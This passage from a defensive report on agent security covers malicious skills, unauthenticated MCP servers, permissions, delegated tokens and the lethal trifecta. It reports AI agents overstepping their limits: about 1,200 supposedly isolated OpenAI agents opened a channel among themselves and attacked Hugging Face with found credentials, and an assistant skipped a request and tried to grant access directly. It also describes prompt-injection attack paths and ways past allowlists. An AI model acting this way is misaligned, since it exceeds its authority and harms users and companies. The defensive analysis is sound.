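By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%. Koi did not count victims, and it sells a product that screens such downloads. Other companies also found malicious skills. Bitdefender classed about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first weeks as malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, whose products now include Koi's.

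ClawHub responded by scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines many virus scanners, and with its own ClawScan. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five harmful skills that neither had blocked:

- Two led Mac users to password-stealing malware through the same kind of fake prerequisite. One of them had a verdict of "Pass" until the middle of May.
- One had 22 megabytes of filler in its documentation, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. Another security company, JFrog, had exposed this skill publicly in March, and it was still available for download two months later.
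- One gave financial advice and downloaded its list of about 60 products from the publisher's server every time it ran. All of the links earned the publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the recommendations at any time after installation.
- One made agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token before anyone else.

ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Five is far fewer than the hundreds that came before, which suggests that the scanning helped. But Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its result can't show what share the scanners missed.

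### MCP servers without authentication

The MCP standard began as a way to connect programs on one computer. Its first version, from November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. Later versions added detailed rules for logging in with OAuth, but Padilla notes that servers may still leave it out.

Zhou and colleagues measured how many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers on the internet require authentication. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two databases of internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that answered as an MCP server should. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one false positive. Of the 7,973 servers, 41% offered their tools with no authentication, 29% required a fixed token or key, and 30% used OAuth.

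The 41% overstates the danger somewhat. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one, much like the support agent's lookup tool in the example above, gave access to a company's internal customer database. It had been put online without a login by mistake, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

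The team also found at least one flaw in each of the 119 servers with OAuth that it tested, some serious enough to let an attacker take over a user's account. The researchers had to leave out 316 servers because of strict company access controls, so the sample was not random, and the excluded servers may well be better protected.

Padilla tested fewer servers more thoroughly, calling tools on 414 of the 640 servers and watching how they behaved. One test asks a tool to fetch an address that exists only inside Amazon's cloud and can hold credentials. A server that normally replied in 0.3 seconds took 11.9 seconds, a sign that it had tried to fetch the address at a stranger's request. The support agent's web page tool could have this flaw, and its description wouldn't reveal it. Across all the servers, Padilla found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting.

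Padilla found that 92% of the tested servers had no OAuth. Some of these may have used a fixed key, so they were not necessarily all open to everyone. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 70%. Padilla also found that 42% of the servers confirmed in one search had disappeared about three days later, and attributes this to developers who put servers online quickly without a security review. Many could equally have been short experiments that ended as planned. Either way, a company that updates its list of servers monthly will be working from an outdated one.

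### Vetting a tool

The support agent's owner should remove the 15 unneeded tools before reviewing anything, since every tool that stays connected needs the same work. The review of each remaining tool has four steps:

1. **Check the source.** Find out who publishes the tool and install it from the address in the publisher's own documentation. The ClawHub campaign included 29 skills with names that imitated ClawHub's own software, in the hope that people would mistype it.
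2. **Pin the version.** Record the exact version and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. For a tool on somebody else's server, store a hash of its description and permitted inputs instead.
3. **Establish what the tool can actually do.** Read the code if it is available. Run the tool with a test account and invented customers, and record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. Unit 42 recommends comparing those addresses with the documentation and treating any difference as a warning sign.
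4. **Approve it again after every change.** Compare the hashes daily. If one has changed, disconnect the tool or keep the old version running until somebody has reviewed the new one.

Reviewing updates before installing them can delay security fixes. If a company takes three weeks to review an update that repairs a flaw, the flaw stays open for those three weeks. The owner can reduce the delay by agreeing in advance who reviews urgent updates.

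Pinning works well for software on the company's own machines but less well for remote servers. If the operator of the web page tool starts keeping copies of everything the agent sends, the description and its hash stay the same. The company can limit what it sends to that server, but it has to rely on the operator's promises about the rest.

A scan before installation has similar limits. It covers the files as they are that day, so it would have missed the product list that the financial skill downloaded later. Skills are also harder to vet because the model decides at run time which tools to call. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on context, task and model. The company should therefore repeat the third step if it gives the support agent a new model, even though none of the hashes has changed.

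## Working out and cutting an agent's permissions

A tool that passes review can still give an agent more power than anyone intended. Tools have their own accounts, and an agent can come across other people's credentials or have other programs act for it. Its effective permissions are everything it can do by all these routes, and they are often wider than the rights listed for its account.

### Adding up the rights

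A reviewer can work them out in passes:

1. List the rights that the company gave to the agent's account.
2. Add every credential the agent can use, including any that someone lent it and any in files it can read, like the token at PocketOS.
3. Look up what each tool's own account can do, and leave out whatever the tool refuses regardless of its input.
4. Add what other agents will do when this one asks.
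5. Go through the list again with the new rights, since a credential found in one pass may open more files or tools. Stop when a pass adds nothing.

For the support agent, the result might look like this, with invented details in the last column:

| Source of rights | What the inventory shows | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Own account | 20 tools, five of them needed | One unneeded tool reads the support team's shared drive |
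| Credentials | Tokens for the mailbox, customer database and payment system | A spreadsheet on the shared drive contains a supervisor's password |
| Tools | Refunds up to $500 | The refund tool's own token can pay any amount, and only the tool's code enforces the limit |
| Other agents | No sub-agents | The IT department's agent resets passwords for anyone who emails from a company address |

The reviewer would miss the supervisor's password in a single pass, because the agent can get it only by first using the tool that reads the drive. Removing that tool takes away the agent's access to both the drive and the password without harming its support work.

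As long as the refund tool's code works, the agent can't refund more than $500, so larger refunds aren't among its effective permissions. But a bug in the tool or the theft of its token would remove that limit, so the reviewer should separately record rights that only a tool's code restricts.

Removing a tool won't solve the problem with the IT agent, because the support agent has to send email. The company has to make the IT agent check whether the sender may reset that particular password.

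Agents can also share rights without anyone planning it. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports METR's findings on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they set up a channel to one another, and around 700 then took part in the attack. They had found working Hugging Face credentials and passed on the access information. A list of each agent's initial permissions would not have included the channel or the shared access.

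### The confused deputy

As in the six agencies' procurement scenario, someone could trick the support agent into using its authority on their behalf, which would make it a confused deputy. A customer is entitled to see one record, but the agent's account can read 40,000. If the kettle email gets the agent to look up ten other customers, the database returns their records because it checks only what the agent's account may read, not what the customer may see.

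Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes an imaginary employee, Emily, who asks the company's assistant for permission to view a client's dashboard. The quickest way to make this work is to let the assistant use a shared administrator account. Emily has few rights, but the assistant can then change anyone's access, and a persuasive user or a document with hidden instructions could get it to do so. The change would look legitimate afterwards because an administrator account made it.

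The article also describes a real test with no attacker. An assistant was supposed to file access requests for people to consider. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant access directly.

An agent with two borrowed logins can do anything that either one allows. The remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person it is acting for have the right to it. The support agent could then open only the customer's own record while working on a ticket, so over 200 tickets it would open at most 200 records, or 0.5% of the total.

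This works only if the ticketing system gives the database the name of the customer the ticket belongs to. If the model supplies the name, a planted instruction can change it. The ticketing system also has to correctly identify who wrote the email. Senders can forge their addresses, so customers may have to log in before the agent discusses their accounts.

For Emily, the article proposes a record of the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard, and permission to submit one request for viewing access. Emily confirms the request before the agent sends it. The permission expires if the agent doesn't use it, and a different dashboard needs a new confirmation.

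### Three ways to log in

An agent can use an employee's login, a service account of its own, or a delegated token, which gives it a small part of someone's authority for a short time. A $40 refund for the kettle would leave a different log entry in each case:

| Login | What the agent can do | Log entry | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's login | Everything the employee can do | "Maria refunded $40" | Whether Maria or the agent did it |
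| Service account | Everything the account can do, on every ticket | "Support agent refunded $40" | Whose request led to the refund |
| Delegated token | One refund on one ticket, within a few minutes | "Support agent refunded $40 for customer 20417, ticket 5123" | Whether a planted instruction misled the agent |

Letting the agent use the employee's login is the worst of the three options. According to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, the log can't show whether the employee started the action, the agent acted for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. If something goes wrong, the company also has to lock the employee out to stop the agent.

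A service account at least separates the agent from the staff, but it doesn't link each action to the request that prompted it. SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key* gives the example of an agent that processes expense reports. The log records that the agent's account called the expenses system, but not whose report it was working on.

A delegated token identifies both the agent and whoever it is acting for. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide by an industry group whose contributors include staff from Google, IBM and Amazon, recommends that such tokens last seconds to minutes. The guide also separates the agent's own rights from those it exercises for someone else. For example, the support agent might always be allowed to read its ticket queue, but need a token issued for a particular ticket to pay a refund.

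Delegation takes more work to set up, and a harmless agent may not need it. For an agent that answers public questions, the Coalition for Secure AI accepts a service account with narrow rights and short-lived credentials. It reserves its full set of controls for capable agents that handle money, personal data or administration. The support agent handles money and personal data, so it belongs in that group.

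### Which standard solves which problem

No single standard provides all of this. Each one below deals with a different part of the problem:

| Problem | Standard | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Which program is calling? | SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) | Gives a running program a cryptographic identity |
| How can the agent use a service without a password? | OAuth 2.0 | Issues tokens with limited rights and a limited life |
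| For whom is the agent acting? | OAuth token exchange | Swaps one token for another that identifies both the agent and the user |
| How can a token cover one refund instead of all refunds? | Rich authorization requests | Describes the exact action, the item it applies to, and any limits |
| How do the limits survive when several programs handle a request? | Transaction tokens | Carry the details of the original request from program to program |
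| How can a company make a stolen token useless? | Demonstrating proof of possession (DPoP) | Makes the sender prove that it holds a secret key |

With these standards in place, the kettle refund could work as follows:

1. The support agent starts up and receives a SPIFFE identity, which it uses to prove which program it is.
2. The ticketing system asks the company's authorization server for a token for this ticket. A rich authorization request limits it to one customer's record and a refund of no more than the $40 the customer paid.
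3. The server issues a token that identifies the agent and the customer and expires after ten minutes.
4. The agent presents the token to the customer database and then to the billing system. Each compares the request with the token's limits.
5. If the model asks for a second customer's record, the database refuses, whatever the email said.

The standards let one system pass a decision to another, but the company still has to make that decision. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample rule for an invoice agent, the agent may make a payment only if it has the right role, its user is an accounts payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list, and a risk score is below 70. The company has to choose the payment limit and the risk threshold, and maintain the supplier list.

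DPoP would help against a thief who finds a token in a log file, but it might not have stopped the Drift thieves. They took their tokens from the supplier's own cloud environment, and they might have taken the keys too if those had been stored there.

### Why chains of agents remain hard

OAuth can handle one agent acting for one person fairly well. According to NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, OAuth doesn't fully settle what happens when that agent passes work to a second agent, which then calls a third. The record of who asked for the work and how much they authorised can get lost.

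The Coalition for Secure AI proposes three rules for such chains. Rights should narrow at each step and never exceed those of the person who started the chain. The organisation should set a maximum number of steps. If someone withdraws permission at any point, everything further down should lose it too.

These rules are hard to follow. To narrow the rights, the first agent has to know what the second will need, but agents often choose their methods while they work. If the first agent passes on too few rights, the job fails, and a hurried developer will probably widen them.

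Withdrawing permission takes time. Suppose every token lasts five minutes and each agent gets a new one for the next agent just before its own expires. A chain of three agents could then keep working for almost 15 minutes, even if someone withdrew the original permission in the first minute. A company can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from, or by making every system check a central list of withdrawn permissions.

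Neither measure is easy to enforce on another company's agent. For outside agents, the Coalition asks an organisation only to limit the rights it grants and how long they last. Its guide is also inconsistent about shared accounts. It tells companies to eliminate them, but elsewhere lets a "crew" of agents working as a team share one. A log might then identify the crew but not the agent that acted.

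### NIST's project on agent identity

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues set out NIST's plan to apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked how a company can establish least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task. SpruceID, a digital identity company, replied that an agent should keep a lasting identity but get temporary permissions for each task, so that staff could follow it through years of logs.

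NIST received about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, used them for a blog post on 27 August about five bad practices:

- People share their own passwords with agents, so nobody can tell who carried out an action.
- Developers give agents keys that last for months, and many of these sit unprotected in configuration files and logs.
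- Companies grant broad access. Agents try many routes quickly and may use a right in a way that no employee would have considered.
- Users run agents under the accounts on their own computers, where an agent can do whatever its user can. NIST suggests confining these agents to a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few connections to the rest of the machine.
- Companies rely too much on human approval, which people start giving without looking.

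The support agent avoids shared passwords and local accounts because it has its own service account, but its access is too broad.

Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October with ten principles, written with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE. They cover both companies' agents and consumers' agents, although the February plan had left the latter for later. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* condenses the ten tenets into these requirements:

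- Every agent has an accountable identity of its own, separate from the people and systems it works for.
- The organisation can trace the agent back to whoever launched it.
- The agent's access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The rules on what an agent may do stay separate from the agent's decisions about what to try.
- The agent's actions go into a log that it cannot alter and that reveals tampering.

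The tenets are meant to work together. To stop a confused deputy, a company needs delegation, least privilege, separate rules and deterministic access decisions, which always give the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances. If the support agent requests another customer's record, software with fixed rules should refuse, without relying on a model that a cleverly worded email might manipulate. How strictly a company applies the tenets depends on the risk of the agent's work and what the agent can reach.

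NIST acknowledges that standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. Adoption is part of the problem. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that agents need detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing "in use and deployment". For example, a company's billing supplier may accept only one all-purpose key, even if the published standard is good. NIST plans to run demonstrations, including one in software development, and then publish a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products.

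### Reach and use

NIST argues for building on existing standards on the grounds that most of the failures are old ones. Its *Back to the Future* adds that companies can already issue narrow tokens that work only for a particular service. The Coalition for Secure AI agrees and advises against separate identity systems for agents. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, says more of the people consulted favor adapting the standards than starting afresh.

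One commenter on NIST's post disagrees, arguing that agents are probabilistic and that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Another, much like Tal, points out that each authorization may be valid while the work as a whole drifts away from what the person wanted.

The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, tried to extend its framework of identity risks to agents and decided that agents needed a separate one. Agents can exist for seconds, people can copy them in large numbers, and their abilities can change while their permissions stay the same. Kantara's decision doesn't show that the underlying standards fail, since a list of risks may need rewriting even if the tokens still work.

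Permissions are worth keeping, though the commenters are right about their limits. Permissions don't control how employees use their access either, and companies don't treat that as a reason to give everyone an administrator account. Narrow permissions leave less room for misuse. If a token allows only one $40 refund to the customer who bought the kettle, the worst the agent can do with that token is issue the refund when it shouldn't.

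Email is harder to restrict in this way. A permission can control whether the agent may send a message and to whom, but not whether the message is true or contains something the customer shouldn't know.

### An experiment in removing tools

Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, tested how far an automatic system could cut an agent's tools. They measured excess access by dividing the number of tools an agent uses by the number available to it. When OpenClaw summarised a document, it used one of 15 tools, a ratio of 0.067. The support agent needs five of 20, a ratio of 0.25, so it has less excess access by this measure. But the ratio counts a refund tool and a calculator equally, so it is a poor guide to the damage an agent could do.

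The AgentWarden system classifies each task from the user's first message and gives the agent a shorter list of tools, chosen by a learned policy. For summaries, it cut the list from 15 tools to four. It also blocks the removed tools in OpenClaw's settings, in case the agent tries to use them anyway, and checks each tool call before it runs. The policy's training rewarded success and penalised unused tools and blocked calls.

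They then ran 100 tasks with different parts of the system turned off:

| Set-up | Average tools available | Share of tools used |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 13.0 | 0.078 |
| Written rules for each type of task | 5.8 | 0.177 |
| Learned policy | 4.5 | 0.227 |

Most of the reduction came from the written rules, which a company could introduce without training anything. The learned policy did a little better here but failed in production testing, where both trained versions offered the agent only a memory search for every task. This probably happened because agents in the training simulation used a fixed share of whatever tools they had, so a very short list looked efficient even if it was useless. AgentWarden now detects this failure and goes back to the written rules.

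A larger test used 500 generated tasks, 100 of which were attacks. AgentWarden blocked 38 of the attacks, and the model itself refused 54. The other eight led to no dangerous tool call. AgentWarden also blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files, which the researchers attributed to unbalanced training data.

The results were much worse on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 949 indirect prompt injection attacks. Attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it. Success on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 90.7% to 89.7%. Sidik and Rokach explain that their system controls which tools an agent calls, while these attacks work through the text that tools return.

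This supports the objection about reach and use, and it fits the kettle email, which works with only the five tools the agent needs. Removing the other 15 would still prevent attacks that depend on them, such as one that directs the agent to the supervisor's password on the shared drive.

The experiment also suggests that a company should remove unneeded rights from the account, not just hide the tools from the model. In a test with another agent program, the program's shell commands ran on the host machine without passing through AgentWarden.

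### Limiting the tools that remain

Once the company has removed the 15 extra tools, the support agent's ratio is 5 / 5 = 1. That ratio is perfect, but the agent can still pay out $100,000 a day, so the next cut has to limit what a necessary tool can do.

A daily ceiling of $2,000 would reduce the maximum loss fiftyfold. It would still allow 50 refunds the size of the kettle's, but only four at the full $500. The company should check its past refunds before choosing a figure. If legitimate refunds often reach $2,000 by lunchtime, customers will wait all afternoon, and staff will soon ask to have the ceiling removed.

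The billing system should enforce the refund ceiling, because every refund has to go through that system. A limit in the refund tool wouldn't stop someone who stole the tool's token and used it directly. The ceiling should apply to all refunds made with the agent's credentials, and neither the agent's account nor the tool's should have permission to raise it.

A thief who stayed within the $2,000 daily ceiling could still take $100,000 in 50 days if nobody noticed. If the billing system resets the total at midnight, the thief could also take $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after. Counting the total over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

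## Finding dangerous combinations of access

A ceiling on refunds limits one tool, but some attacks combine several. The kettle email gets the support agent to look up other customers and then send their details to an outsider. Access to private data and a way to send it outside the company would each do little harm alone. A reviewer who assesses each tool separately can therefore approve both and leave the company exposed.

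### Safe alone, unsafe together

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives this problem a mathematical form. An ordinary graph links one thing to one other thing, so it can express "whoever has A can get B". Spera uses a hypergraph, in which a link can start from several things and works only if all of them are present. Suppose the support agent has its five necessary tools, but not the tokens that limit it to one customer per ticket. Three such links matter:

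- planted text + record lookup → customer records in the context
- customer records in the context + outgoing email → records in the attacker's hands
- customer records in the context + web fetching → records in the attacker's hands

Software can start with what is present at first, apply every link whose conditions hold, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. Here the records reach the attacker in the second round. If the company removes outgoing email, the records still reach the attacker through web fetching.

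Spera proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe but become unsafe when combined. The smallest example has two harmless capabilities and a forbidden third that requires both. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. An ordinary graph can represent the combination with an extra node meaning "has both", but somebody has to think of adding that node.

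Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often dangerous combinations occur among 1,520 skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. Their scanner looked for eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and for ten dangerous combinations of them. It found 651 skills with no dangerous combination on their own, but 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills had at least one. Usually, one skill in the pair could read files and the other could connect to the network.

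Most of the warnings were false. The scanner reacted to words in a skill's documentation as well as to its code. After two language models and a person examined a sample of 200 warnings, the team estimated that about 18% were real risks. This suggests that roughly 4% of the pairs are dangerous, which is more than 8,000 pairs that nobody could find by scanning one skill at a time.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. The support agent's original 20 tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, while the five it needs form 10 of each. That is another reason to remove the unneeded tools first.

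### Attack paths through an agent

The attack path through the cloud notebook began with a public network address and a software flaw. A path through the support agent looks different:

1. A stranger sends an email to the support address.
2. The agent reads it, and the planted text enters the context.
3. The model follows the text and looks up other customers.
4. The agent emails their details to the stranger, or puts them into a web address and fetches it.

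The attack starts with content that the agent reads, and each tool is an edge to the next step. No step uses a software flaw that the company could patch, and blocking email from strangers would stop the agent from doing its job.

Drawing such paths automatically requires classifying each tool by the part it could play. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) sorts MCP tools into those that take in outside text, those that read private data and those that contact the network. The support agent's web tool belongs to the first and third groups because it brings in outside text and sends requests.

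A malicious supplier can use another supplier's tool as a link in an attack path. In *Trivial Trojans* (2025), a weather server that cannot query a banking server directly can instruct the assistant to do so and then receive the answer.

Attack paths can also run through several agents. *ATAG* (2025) extends MulVAL, a program that generates attack graphs, with rules for agents. One rule marks an agent as vulnerable if an attacker can inject instructions into the agent before it, its own model has a particular known weakness, and it can interact with the internet. An agent can therefore be on an attack path even if it never reads email from strangers.

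### The lethal trifecta

A simpler test looks for the three conditions behind EchoLeak: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison (2025) names these conditions in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* and warns against combining them in one agent.

The ability to communicate externally is easy to overlook. Any tool that makes web requests can send stolen data in the address, even if it only loads images. A link that the user clicks can also carry the data. A single tool can supply all three elements. For example, GitHub's MCP server could read public comments written by an attacker, open private code, and publish the results.

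Willison is suspicious of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until one version gets through. Removing one of the three elements is more reliable, and the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026. Willison explains that it limits outbound requests with fixed rules but doesn't try to keep out planted instructions, which can still distort an answer.

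Restricting the way out is harder than it sounds, as the link filter in EchoLeak showed. Willison has collected other cases:

- Salesforce's agent could load images only from approved addresses, but one approved domain had expired. Researchers registered it and received data about sales leads there. They had planted their instructions through a public enquiry form.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a list of approved domains, including Anthropic's own. Researchers got it to upload files to Anthropic under an attacker's account.
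- Claude's chat product could fetch only web addresses that came from permitted places, which included links on pages it had already fetched. A researcher used such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed that permission.

An approved list therefore has to account for who can receive data at each address, not just which company owns it. Somebody also has to check that the company still owns the address.

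The trifecta covers only data theft. It would not flag an agent that reads strangers' email and pays refunds but has no access to private data, even though an instruction planted in an email could cost the company money. It also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta but counts changes as well as communication. An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

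- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" includes paying a refund or deleting a file. If a job needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta considers the rule necessary until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

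Meta's main example is an assistant that manages someone's inbox. Without untrusted input (A), it reads mail only from trusted senders. Without private data (B), it works in a test environment. Without unrestricted external communication (C), it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft. A stranger can't trick any of these versions into forwarding the inbox, but each is less convenient than the original.

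An agent's access can also change during a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. An instruction planted in a web page may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send the files anywhere.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because it covers harm besides data theft. The rule still leaves gaps. An agent without access to anything sensitive can be manipulated into sending spam or giving false answers. The PocketOS agent could have deleted the database without reading any untrusted text. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that users may approve actions blindly.

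The rule applies to a single session, but an instruction stored in the agent's memory can take effect in a later one, as in the MemoryDojo experiments. A new session therefore counts as free of untrusted input only if the agent's memory is also free of it.

### Microsoft's checks for agents

In January 2026 Microsoft described how Defender looks for such combinations. It examines each agent's tools and settings, and has separate flags for three conditions:

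- **Risk of indirect prompt injection.** Defender judges this from what the tools do together and how much harm their misuse could cause. It recommends guardrails if the agent lacks them.
- **High autonomy.** If an agent also has a high injection risk, Defender recommends adding human approval.
- **Coordination of other agents.** An attacker who takes over a coordinator can influence every agent under it. Some coordinators also deal with customers directly, which makes them easier to reach.

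Defender also draws attack paths to agents. One example leads from an internet-exposed API to an agent that uses sensitive data, and shows which storage container the data comes from. Another leads to a coordinator agent on Microsoft's Foundry platform.

The support agent would probably get the flags for injection risk and autonomy, since it reads strangers' email and pays refunds without approval. It has no sub-agents, so it isn't a coordinator. Microsoft's description doesn't include a false-alarm rate, which matters because most of the ClawHub scanner's warnings were false.

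An empty attack path list doesn't mean that an agent with a public inbox is safe, so a company should also check the injection flag. Microsoft's *Identify attack paths and choke points* says that the software reports only paths that an outsider could really exploit, and highlights points where several paths meet. It calls an empty list "a positive security signal", but its examples of entry points are exposed machines and public storage.

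### Scoring a path

Flagging a dangerous combination of access doesn't show which repair would make an attack hardest. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) proposes a way to compare repairs while a system is still being designed. Its case study is a healthcare assistant that uses health records to answer patients and clinicians. The paper considers attackers who want to distort medical advice, steal records, or block access to them.

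The method divides each attack into preconditions, which put the attacker in a position to act, and execution, the attack itself. Each step gets an exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for rating software flaws:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors are how close the attacker has to be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR), and whether a legitimate user has to do something (UI). A simple remote attack that needs no login or help from a user gets the highest score, 3.89.

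The score is based on the easiest option when the attacker has several alternatives, and on the hardest step when the attacker needs all of them. A whole path requires both its preconditions and its execution, so its score is the lower of those two scores.

For prompt injection aimed at medical advice, Nagaraja and Bahsi list five ways to gain control of what the model reads. They range from 2.07 for using a stolen key to 3.89 for taking over a user's computer. The injection itself also scores 3.89, so the path does too. Adding 3.60 for the harm gives 7.5 out of 10 after rounding. They then recalculated it with different defences:

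| Defences | Path exploitability | Overall score | Cost level (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect sessions on users' computers | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Add guardrails around prompts | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five ways in and require human approval for high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Human approval doesn't improve the score in the last row because the ways in are already just as hard to exploit. Nagaraja and Bahsi still see value in it as a last resort.

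The scores are better for comparing repairs than for comparing dangers, because 13 of the 15 paths in the study scored exactly 7.5 before any defences. The scores come from published flaws in other software that resemble each step, and the study did not attack a working system. The study also leaves out spread into other systems, which is often the main worry with an agent.

Two of the method's assumptions probably make the defences look stronger than they are. It treats an injection as complex if most of the ways in are complex, even though an attacker would choose a simple one. It also assumes that guardrails make injection much harder, but Willison reports that adaptive attackers got past most of 12 published defences over 90% of the time.

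For the support agent, sending an email would score the maximum of 3.89. Stronger staff passwords can't lower that score because the company wants strangers to write in, so the fixes have to come later in the path.

### Removing each element from the support agent

The support agent has all three elements of the trifecta even with only its five necessary tools. The customer database and the mailbox contain private data. Untrusted text comes from customers and web pages. Email and web fetching can both send data out. If the agent puts a customer's phone number in a web address on the attacker's server and fetches that address, the server can log the number whatever page it returns.

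Letting the agent reply only to the ticket's sender would stop the kettle email as written, because that email directs the details to an outside address. But an attacker who sends the ticket could still ask for the ten customers' details in the reply.

The company therefore also needs to prevent a confused deputy by limiting the agent's lookups to the verified customer's record. The mail tool needs a similar limit because the mailbox contains other customers' messages. With both limits, an attacker who writes a ticket can get only their own details.

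Even if the customer is honest, the agent could read a planted web page while working on the ticket, and instructions on that page could make it send the customer's record out in a web request. Limiting the agent to a fixed list of the company's own help pages would prevent this, as long as outsiders can't edit those pages.

The table compares the possible changes:

| Change | Records a malicious ticket could expose | Records a malicious web page could expose | Cost |
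|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any of 40,000 | Any of 40,000 | None |
| Reply only to the ticket's sender | Any of 40,000 | Any of 40,000, through web fetching | Low: the agent can't write to a courier or colleague |
| Fetch only listed help pages | Any of 40,000, by email | None, unless someone tampers with a listed page | Low: the agent can't check other websites |
| Limit lookups and mail to the verified sender | The sender's own | The record of the customer being served | Moderate: customers must log in |
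| Make all three changes above | The sender's own | None, unless someone tampers with a listed page | Moderate |
| Remove lookups and limit mail to the current ticket | None | None | High: the agent can't check orders before paying refunds |
| Have a person approve every email and web request | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer | High: about 200 emails a day, plus web requests |

Removing an element completely makes the agent much less useful. Without untrusted content, it couldn't read customers' email, which is its job. Without private data, it could answer only general questions. Without a way to send information out, it could only write drafts, and even at one minute each, checking 200 of them would take a person three hours and 20 minutes a day.

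Limiting lookups and mail to the verified sender is the best first step because it reduces the number of customers at risk on each ticket from 40,000 to one. The list of help pages then protects that customer with little extra burden. Replying only to the sender is worth adding, but it achieves little alone.

The agent would still violate the Rule of Two under a strict reading, because it reads untrusted email, uses private data and sends replies without supervision. Refunds are the more serious remaining problem, because a planted instruction could make the agent issue a refund that the customer doesn't deserve, within the limits on the token and the $2,000 daily ceiling.

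### What a static graph cannot decide

A graph of the support agent's access shows that it can look up a customer and send an email. The agent does both on ordinary tickets, so the graph can't show whether a particular email is a helpful reply or a leak. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to renew the subscription.

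*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in which an agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary outside, passing every permission check. Its solution tracks the data while the agent works. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) also describes a way to check combinations of calls during the run.

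A graph also cannot show how likely a model is to follow a harmful instruction. Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models the same pairs of skills and directly asked them to download and run an unknown program. Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials, Opus 4.7 usually issued only the download, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused. In a separate test on six other models, compliance was highest with no skills installed (17 of 18 trials, compared with 11 of 18 with a dangerous pair). Although the skills determined what was possible, the outcome depended largely on the request and the model. Changing the support agent's model may therefore change a company's risk without changing the graph.

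The graph goes out of date when an agent gains tools or abilities during a run. The agent may load a new skill, or a read-only connector may gain the ability to write. OpenAI recommends blocking new abilities until their owner has reviewed them, both alone and in combination with the existing ones. Wang and colleagues built a checker that recalculates the combinations in less than a millisecond for each installation. But it has to run before the agent can use the new tool, and it depends on an accurate description of what the tool does.

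## Checking actions before they run

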